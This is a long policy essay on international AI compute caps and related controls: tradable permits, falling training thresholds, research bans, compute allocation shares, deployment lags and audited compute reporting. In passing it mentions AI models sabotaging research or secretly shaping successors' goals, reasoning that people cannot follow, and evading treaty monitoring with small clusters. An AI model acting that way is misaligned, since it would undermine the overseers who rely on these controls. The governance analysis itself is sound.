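A cap of fourfold growth a year is loose by the standards of the mid-2020s. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute grew about 2.2-fold a year. In the story, the cap limits growth only because robots and AI have begun to build factories, which build more robots and chips. Fourfold a year is about 0.38% a day, which is faster than either of the two schedules worked out above.

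Growth in the total stock of compute slows later in the scenario. A supplement to the scenario, quoted by the research organisation Forethought, puts this growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (roughly fivefold) from 2030 to 2033 and 0.1 to 0.3 (roughly 1.3-fold to twofold) from 2034 to 2040. Some summaries of the plan give one doubling a year, which matches compute growth only at the top of the later range. That rate is also close to the growth of the American economy in the scenario, which *Plan A by AI 2040* puts at a little over 80% a year from 2033.

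### Tradable permits

The countries enforce the production cap through cap-and-trade, a system best known from pollution control. Each government decides how many machines its economy may have and issues that many permits. Companies can buy and sell the permits, so they go to whoever expects to earn the most from another robot or chip. According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. By 2032, permits are so scarce that one for a single robot costs about $200,000. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* would have expected an even higher price.

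Permits make it easy to control a total, because nobody has to decide which company deserves the next chip. They would be a poor way to limit the size of training runs, because the danger comes from the single largest run, and trading would let one rich company buy enough permits to carry it out. Plan A therefore needs its capability ceiling as well as its permits.

Dividing the total between countries may be harder than trading within them. The reviewer sees no obvious formula that both China and the United States would accept. Allowing each country the same number of robots per person would shrink China's lead over the United States, while the Americans would object to allocations based on how many robots each country already has. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. He suggests leaving robots out of the main deal and returning to them a year or two later.

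The plan also considers permits for ordinary electronics. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to roughly double, someone might gather enough of it to train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that governments could respond by introducing cap-and-trade for consumer chips, having manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both.

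*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) uses the method for a different purpose. It would reduce the computation that companies use to run AI, in order to cut emissions and let universities and smaller companies profit from efficiency. It is not designed to prevent the training of dangerous models, and a company could comply with it while building one.

### Chips as dry tinder

Under Plan A, the world's stock of chips grows while the two governments hold back the software. Tom Davidson considers this dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the new data centres to wooden structures that a city builds to study a fire outside its gates, and that would help the fire spread if it got in.

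The fire in this comparison is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. In the authors' figures, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and they estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson calculates from these figures that the explosion would run 25 times faster than it would have without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and a day or less after one in 2040.

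Software also accumulates, because companies must publish the algorithms they discover, including those the treaty's members consider too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could therefore use all the banned methods at once. The number of countries and companies able to do this would grow during the 2030s.

The speeds are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips are available. More compute would not shorten an experiment that takes a week to produce its result, for example. But even a much smaller acceleration could leave governments too little time to react, which is enough for Davidson's argument.

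Plan A addresses this problem, which Davidson raised in comments on a draft, with a proposal called mutually assured compute destruction. Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If either side cheats, the other withholds the messages and destroys the data centres, returning the world to roughly the computing power it had before the deal.

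Davidson doubts that the victim of a violation would destroy the cheat's data centres, since it could expect to lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike would here deter the victim from responding. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Both countries keep some older chips safely in storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal, and if the rest were destroyed, China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. The plan also requires destroying chip factories and robots, since otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but the plan is meant to keep AI under control, and this would mean trusting AI with a decision to bomb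 another country's industry.

Davidson leans towards the reverse of Plan A, at least at first. Governments would stop building up compute and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. But getting the same ability from fewer chips may require systems that reason in a form people cannot follow, whereas more compute makes it possible to run large models that reason in readable text. Better software also leaks more easily to secret projects. However, he points out that a government that starts with software can add chips later, while one that starts with chips would have to destroy very valuable property to change course. He is not certain which is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A as a whole.

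In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another commenter proposed a similar variant that would heavily restrict the supply of chips but not try to stop algorithmic progress. He thought it might gain 15 to 30 years. That would require the chip shortage to slow the discovery of better algorithms too. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in a little over six years with no additional chips.

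## Limits that fall as algorithms improve

Developers can keep improving AI under a fixed compute cap because they keep learning to do more with the same compute. Drafters who wanted to hold capability roughly steady therefore proposed lowering the cap over time. The first two versions of this proposal were each about a sentence long.

### From a magazine essay to an open letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a falling limit in an essay published in *TIME* on 29 March 2023, which the EA Forum carries as *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of a week earlier, which called for a six-month pause, because he thought it asked for too little. He called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and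 to "move it downward over the coming years" as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He said he might exempt systems trained only to solve problems in biology, provided they were not trained on internet text and never began to talk or plan, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky gave no starting figure for the ceiling and no rate at which it should fall, and he did not say who should move it. These gaps matter less in his plan than they would in other proposals, because his plan removes the big clusters and the ceiling only has to limit what people can do on the remaining machines as methods improve.

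Tolga Bilge's open letter of October 2023 called for a milder measure, a treaty that would stop capabilities from escalating unchecked while keeping the benefits of AI. Governments would set international limits on the compute used to train any one model, "with a procedure to lower these over time" as algorithms improve. They would also found a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, and give people access to models whose abilities stay within estimated safe limits, so that countries and companies have less reason to race. A commission would monitor compliance. The letter builds on Yudkowsky's idea by calling for a procedure to lower the limits, but it does not specify one.

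### The first full treaty text

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, put the idea into treaty articles with specific numbers. It contains a complete "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Bilge's TAISC draft.

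The treaty sets two compute limits. Above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit all AI systems, whether civilian or military. Above the Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, developers and users must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security rules, probabilistic risk assessments and third-party audits. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute. That ban could cover a dangerous system below the Moratorium Threshold, but somebody would have to recognise the system first, probably after its developer had trained it.

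The treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation but has no rule for converting the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use.

The ban above the Moratorium Threshold covers possession and use as well as development, and the text has no exception for older models. If a company lawfully trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the parties then lowered the limit to 3.3 × 10^23, the company would have to delete the model. Everyone who owns a model just below the limit therefore has a reason to lobby against the next cut. MIRI's later draft avoids this by letting people keep existing models, but this leaves more capable models in circulation.

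Miotti writes in a summary of the treaty that both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time", but no article obliges the parties to lower either one. The parties must meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold and discuss possible changes to both limits. They recognise that dangerous AI will need less compute as algorithms and prompting techniques improve, but the articles give no formula, minimum cut or voting rule for lowering the limits.

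The treaty gives an international agency the power to adjust the limits, but that agency does not exist when the treaty takes effect. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. Once it exists, it may also lift the moratorium if it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

If the negotiations stall or the Geneva meeting ends in disagreement, the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, which allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Dalrymple's limit rises when his board does nothing, and Miotti's stays fixed, so governments have to act under either proposal to hold capability steady. A drafter could reverse this by making the cut automatic and requiring a vote to stop it. The treaty would then need an agreed rate of decline, which is the hardest number to supply.

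A yearly review is also slow given how fast algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler advise regulators to revise compute thresholds every few months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap that the parties correct once a year permits about three times the intended effective compute just before each correction. With quarterly corrections, the excess is at most about 32 per cent.

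### How fast algorithms improve

The early measurements come from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later methods needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 1/44 as much compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year.

Algorithms for language models have improved faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024. MIRI used roughly the same figure.

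Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They began by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 test scores. Then they had to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. For this they wrote

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra capability comes from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in a family share a training recipe, so differences in capability between them come mostly from compute. The average was k = 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

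The same data produce very different estimates. The estimated rate is about fivefold a year with k from the first LLaMA family alone, fourfold with k from the second, and twentyfold with k from LLaMA 3.1. The researchers distrust the last result but had no strong reason to discard it. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

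Capability at the frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also estimated that it would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if nobody increased training compute. On that estimate, a fixed cap removes a little under half of the yearly gain, which is a strong argument for lowering the cap over time.

In late 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid these models, which exceed it by a factor of up to 100. Better methods would close a hundredfold gap in 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, or in 2.6 years if it grows sixfold every year.

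Algorithms may not improve steadily enough for limits to follow a schedule. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Loss also depends on compute, so algorithmic progress did not necessarily speed up sevenfold.

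gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, on chips it already had. This seems plausible, and it is hardly better news for a yearly review. Useful methods can pile up inside a company for years without showing in any finished model. The delegates in Geneva would measure slow progress at one meeting after another, and then a leap.

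### Where the ratchet leads

If the cap starts at C₀ and efficiency grows g-fold a year, then holding effective compute constant for t years requires

cap = C₀ / g^t

The table starts from the 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and MIRI both chose. It assumes a chip that does 10^15 useful operations per second. An H100 reaches that rate only at its peak, though newer chips are faster.

| Years | Cap at threefold progress | Time on one chip | Cap at sixfold progress | Time on one chip |
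|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 32 years | 10^24 | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 11 years | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.5 years | 2.8 × 10^22 | 11 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 14 months | 4.6 × 10^21 | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 143 days | 7.7 × 10^20 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 48 days | 1.3 × 10^20 | 36 hours |

At the start, a developer would need about 130 such chips to reach the cap within three months. After two years of threefold annual progress, 14 chips would be enough, and after five years a single chip would reach the cap in half the time.

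No inspectorate could police training on so few chips. Inspectors can detect a large cluster by the power it draws, but a single H100 draws only about as much as a hair dryer. MIRI's draft also leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored. Such a cluster would at first need two years to reach the cap, but after two years of falling limits it would need only 81 days if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 20 days if they improved sixfold.

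*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must monitor more and more compute as algorithmic efficiency improves, or monitor a great deal from the start. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem, since a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and hardware keeps getting cheaper at this rate, a developer could match a run at MIRI's initial limit that originally cost $1 million for about $1,100 after five years, or $35 if efficiency improves sixfold every year.

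Miotti's lower limit, the Danger Threshold, runs into the same problem sooner. If the parties leave it at 10^21 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold falls below it in a little over six years with threefold progress a year, or in less than four with sixfold, and the regulated zone between the two disappears. If they lower it at the same rate as the Moratorium Threshold, then after five years of threefold progress a company would need third-party audits and risk assessments for about 70 minutes of computing on one chip.

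The figures depend heavily on g, which the evidence leaves uncertain. At the top of the range that Ho and colleagues give, the cap after five years would be 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP, or about three seconds of computing on one chip. At the bottom, the cap would never change. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough that any government that dislikes a proposed cut can cite a respectable estimate to oppose it.

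A falling cap can hold capability roughly steady for a few years, until the limit reaches machines that are too small and too common to monitor. Each tenfold increase in the starting limit postpones that point by 2.1 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 1.3 years if they improve sixfold, but it also allows more capable models throughout. Miotti wants to wait until an agency knows how to build such systems safely, so the ratchet is adequate for that purpose only if the knowledge arrives within those years.

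The problem came up again among people who rely on compute monitoring in December 2026, when the LessWrong user backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements. backslashN singled out Plan A, which makes algorithmic discoveries public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26. That would still be about 100 times the cap in treaties that set it at 10^24, though at the rates above the gap would close within years.

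### Whether the gains reach small runs

The calculation assumes that better algorithms help a small training run as much as a large one. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption but say they lack the data to test it. If the assumption is wrong, the cap need not fall as fast.

There are good reasons to doubt that a better algorithm improves efficiency equally at every scale of training. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who measured the gain at the frontier would divide the cap by 4, although developers training at 10^20 FLOP had gained only 10 per cent.

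A company's estimate of its progress also depends on how much compute it uses for the comparison. In Davidson's second example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, and reports a gain of about threefold. But part of that gain appears only because the new model is larger. If the company instead trains a model with the new methods and 10^25 FLOP, it finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a 2.5-fold gain.

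Davidson asked whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, and he thinks the correction is small because companies probably measure every few months. The correction could be larger under a falling cap, because the permitted runs shrink every year, so regulators need to know how much a method helps at a scale the industry passed long ago.

Some direct evidence comes from very small training runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

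At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP cap would fall to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP after five years. One H100 would need 16 months to do that much computation, compared with 48 days under the faster ratchet, and sixteen H100s would need about a month. The cap falls much more slowly this way, but that only delays the point at which it becomes unenforceable.

The experiment may also understate what developers would achieve under a cap. Patel and Han studied only pretraining and public methods, and tested their models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice. More importantly, the leading companies in those years were looking for methods that work in very large runs, because that was where they made their money. A cap would give all of them a reason to improve small runs instead.

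Distillation can also transfer some of a large model's advantage to a smaller one, which is why Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. If a falling cap did not count the compute used to train the larger model, developers could use old, powerful models to train small ones that comply with the cap. Dalrymple and Aguirre's proposal to count the compute used to train a model's predecessors would prevent this in principle. So would Miotti's ban on possessing the larger models, as long as nobody has kept a copy.

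On the other hand, researchers under a cap could no longer test ideas at scale, which might slow the discovery of better algorithms, though how much is unknown. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that progress may speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs grow little, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

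### Who measures the progress

The Geneva conference needs someone to report g, the gain in algorithmic efficiency, for the previous year. The companies know this figure best, but they have an incentive to understate it, because under a falling cap a larger reported gain contributes to a larger cut in the compute they may use for training.

Outside evaluators have only partly succeeded in getting such information. In late 2026 METR, an AI evaluation organisation, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, with unusually good access to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so that confidential details would not speed up its competitors. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk. But much of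 the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other governments would have to take the conclusions on trust, which they may not do when a number in a treaty depends on them.

Anthropic goes further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposes to publish how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the kind of access its own risk teams have. These evaluators could probably estimate g, although none of the three measures is an estimate of it.

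The alternative is to use public benchmark scores, which don't require any company's permission. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. Under realistic conditions it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, which is quick enough for a quarterly review. But it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations with no acceleration. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, which is sensible because a treaty that cut the cap automatically at every alarm would soon lose its members.

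The dispute over lowering a legal threshold in 2026 gives some idea of how such a review might go. Anthropic had described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's Senate Bill 53, an AI transparency law. IT之家 reports that from June 2026 Anthropic recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said that the higher figure could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. The 10^26 figure dates from the US executive order of October 2023. If efficiency had tripled every year since then, the threshold would have had to fall nineteenfold to keep pace, which is more than the tenfold cut Anthropic recommended.

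David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Four days later Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had used less than a tenth of the amount Sacks gave. He may still be right about the very largest models. But the participants disagreed by a factor of ten or more about C, which a developer can count, in a debate over a threshold that only triggers duties. A falling cap would also require them to agree on A.

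An agency could avoid part of this problem by training models itself. Every few months it would train a model with the best methods it knew, using exactly the permitted compute, and test the result. This would measure how capable models trained at the cap can be without extrapolating from results at the frontier, and no run would cost much more than a million dollars. The agency would still miss methods that companies keep secret. It would also have to employ people to work out how to build the most capable model within the limit, and their discoveries would help anyone trying to evade the treaty.

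## Restricting research so that the limit holds

If governments could slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A, the cap could fall more slowly. Suppose a restriction on research allowed only six months' worth of progress each year, so that efficiency grew about 1.7-fold annually instead of threefold. To hold effective compute steady, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would then have to fall to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP after five years. A single chip would need two years to complete a run of that size, compared with 48 days for a run at the lower cap needed without the restriction.

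Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can detect research. PauseAI would limit what researchers publish, MIRI would ban some research topics, and the AI Futures Project would limit how much computing power companies use for research.

### Limits on publication and hardware

PauseAI's proposed pause on large training runs is enforceable only while such runs are expensive. PauseAI (2024) expects costs to fall, and someone may eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. To prepare for that, it suggests that governments consider limiting publication and hardware.

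The publication limits would cover algorithms that make training much more efficient, methods for spreading a training run over many locations, and improvements in how existing models run. PauseAI gives the example of the transformer, the model design behind nearly all recent language models, and warns that another such jump could come at any time. The hardware limits would cover lithography, chip design and new kinds of computing, such as photonic and quantum computing.

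PauseAI proposes to enforce the publication ban the way states enforce bans on illegal pornography. This comparison is too optimistic, because a police officer can recognise an illegal image, but only an expert could tell that a training algorithm matters. The algorithm may also be just a few lines of mathematics that one researcher can explain to another in conversation. The failed American attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm is a closer parallel.

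A publication ban also slows the spread of discoveries more than it slows discovery. A large company with its own researchers could keep improving its methods in private and use them in every run the cap allows. The ban would mainly hold back people who depend on published work, which fits PauseAI's worry about superintelligence on home computers. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their algorithms.

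Limits on hardware would keep a FLOP from getting cheaper, which would make a cap easier to enforce. They would also hold back products well beyond AI, because some of the same manufacturing processes produce chips for phones.

### Banned research and the whitelist

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but presents it as the only way to make a compute limit last. It warns of sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady progress that erodes a cap. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

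The agreement restricts research that would materially advance the world toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- training methods that would work outside monitored data centres or evade the compute thresholds
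- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal. An international body's Research Controls division sorts everything on the restricted list into Controlled Research and Banned Research. Governments must monitor Controlled Research and give the division access to it. Nobody may carry out Banned Research, and countries may not fund, host, teach or publish it.

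The words "significantly" and "dramatically" may exempt much of the progress that the drafters fear. About 23 improvements of 5 per cent each would triple efficiency, though none would be dramatic on its own. The drafters' commentary also says the ban must cover better ways of running models, but the list mentions only training methods and chips. The division could close both gaps by using its power to redraw the boundaries, but it would have to decide how small an improvement is worth banning.

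The agreement also sets a whitelist of techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the threshold where monitoring begins. Developers may use only those techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check the training code before approving a run. The drafters want inspectors to treat any novel method as evidence of illegal research. In practice, methods that predate the agreement would stay available, and later ones would need approval.

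The whitelist makes secret research less rewarding, because nobody can openly use a forbidden discovery in a monitored run. It doesn't prevent the discovery, because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Patel and Han's experiments comparing training recipes and datasets used at most a thousandth of that.

Every member country has a representative in the Research Controls division, but the United States and China make the final decisions. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body can immediately change which research is restricted. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries, approves it. Either country can therefore block a lasting ban on a new method, including a method that its own researchers have just found useful.

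The drafters' plan for enforcing the ban depends on how few people could break it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments might also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did from 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists from selling their skills.

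A research ban is harder to enforce when many people know something about AI. The drafters estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. They concede that a few people working on another kind of AI with ordinary computers would be harder to detect, although this is one of the dangers the ban is meant to address.

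A ban on teaching and publishing would also seriously restrict scientific freedom. The drafters respond by citing precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. The courts never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. The United States also controlled the export of cryptography as a munition until 1996. *Restricting dangerous research*, a review of restrictions on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research, finds policy problems in all four fields.

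The nuclear precedent shows that a democracy can restrict research for decades. It is weaker evidence that a restriction would work for AI, because private companies already hold most of the knowledge and experiments don't require a material like uranium. The drafters hope that the ban can be narrow and do negligible harm outside AI. They admit that a government could misuse the power to track researchers, but they expect a race to superintelligence to concentrate power far more.

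### Limits on how companies divide their compute

Interviews and employment records are useful as long as people do the research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human involvement. Monitoring a few thousand researchers under a treaty could then miss most of the research. But AI systems still need chips to operate and run experiments, and the AI Futures Project proposes to limit the chips.

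The first proposals for such restrictions came in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that American companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, including research that makes models more capable. For a temporary pause, the government could raise the share for serving customers to 100 per cent.

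The government would measure the capability of the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. Officials could respond to the capability they observe without first estimating A, as the falling cap requires. They would still need good tests and access to models that companies would rather keep private.

Someone also has to decide what counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Lifland and colleagues avoid the question by requiring companies to publish all code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company then has little reason to use that share for commercial secrets, and outsiders can spot blatant cheating. But any advance in capability that comes out of this work is available to everyone, including foreign competitors.

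In their November proposal, Dean and Larsen instead classify as capabilities research any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This closes the loophole but penalises safety research that also improves capabilities. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute used for work outside that category.

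Safety compute may not need to come mainly from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who limits both what customers lose and how long any capability may be delayed. If development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, lowers the chance to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

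That is an argument against reserving 70 per cent for customers, but it depends on the model's assumption that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger, and on its limit on delay, which excludes the long slowdowns that most of the other drafters want. Someone who doubts that safety research will succeed quickly has more reason to cut capabilities research.

These rules restrict scientists much less than MIRI's ban. They apply to a few companies, leave university research alone and require more publication. The usual objection is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues reply that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also have weaker models to imitate and fewer advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.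 He considers this lead more important than being a few months ahead in research.

### A delay before models may do research

As an alternative to fixed shares, Lifland and colleagues propose that companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use a new model at once, but the company could not yet use it to help build the next one. The lag would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. It would also delay a model's opportunity to sabotage research or secretly shape its successor's goals.

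Amodei proposes a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, with an agency able to extend it. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that models will reach the dangerous level after six more generations, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks.

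Even that may be too generous, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits. The AI Futures Project has modelled several such delays, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports as medians with wide uncertainty:

| Rule | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
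|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. By comparison, delaying one large pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

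The difference shows why these proposals restrict research as well as training. A company that stops training but keeps improving its methods builds up a "software overhang", as Lifland (2026) calls it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Others could also steal these methods before the company uses them.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find a cap on research compute about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would prefer to have both. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag works better over the long term. They consider the choice close enough that advocates should push for whichever is politically easier.

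### Audited accounts of compute

Both rules need reliable information about what a company's chips are doing. An auditor has to check that the chips it knows about are doing the work the company reports, and that the company has no other chips. Lifland argues that even a lag needs these checks, because without them a company could run the restricted model on chips that nobody monitors.

Dean and Larsen would have companies publish a breakdown of their compute use about every two weeks, with an independent auditor checking the figures. AI systems and people would classify the logged work together. Each report would state the likely error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company did not class as capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. The company could publish the reports under California's Senate Bill 53 at first,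 and later in its financial statements, where false claims carry real liability.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would be reliable during an actual slowdown, when a company would gain a lot by understating its research. Executives might lie, or staff might mislead executives. A team could also describe borderline projects in whatever way suits the company, without lying outright. Dean and Larsen believe that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Legal liability would also help, because it would give a chief executive a personal reason to check that the figures are true.

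### How a 15 per cent cap could gain a year

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simplified calculation shows what this requires. Economists often model research with an equation of this kind:

growth rate of A = R / D

R is research effort, which includes both experiments and the labour of people and AI systems. D is difficulty, which rises as researchers use up the easy ideas. A company that moves chips from research to customers lowers R. If R is k times smaller throughout, every advance takes k times as long, so

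delay = (k − 1) × T

where T is the time that the same progress would have taken without the cap.

Dean and Larsen's example company uses 66 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15 per cent cap cuts that compute by a factor of 4.4. Research slows by less than that, because people and AI systems can plan their experiments more carefully when they have fewer chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes progress about five times faster, a figure Forethought used in its argument against Plan A. At that rate, a 4.4-fold cut makes progress about 2.8 times slower, so work that would have taken about six and a half months without the cap takes about a year longer.

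The table keeps T at that value and changes one other assumption at a time.

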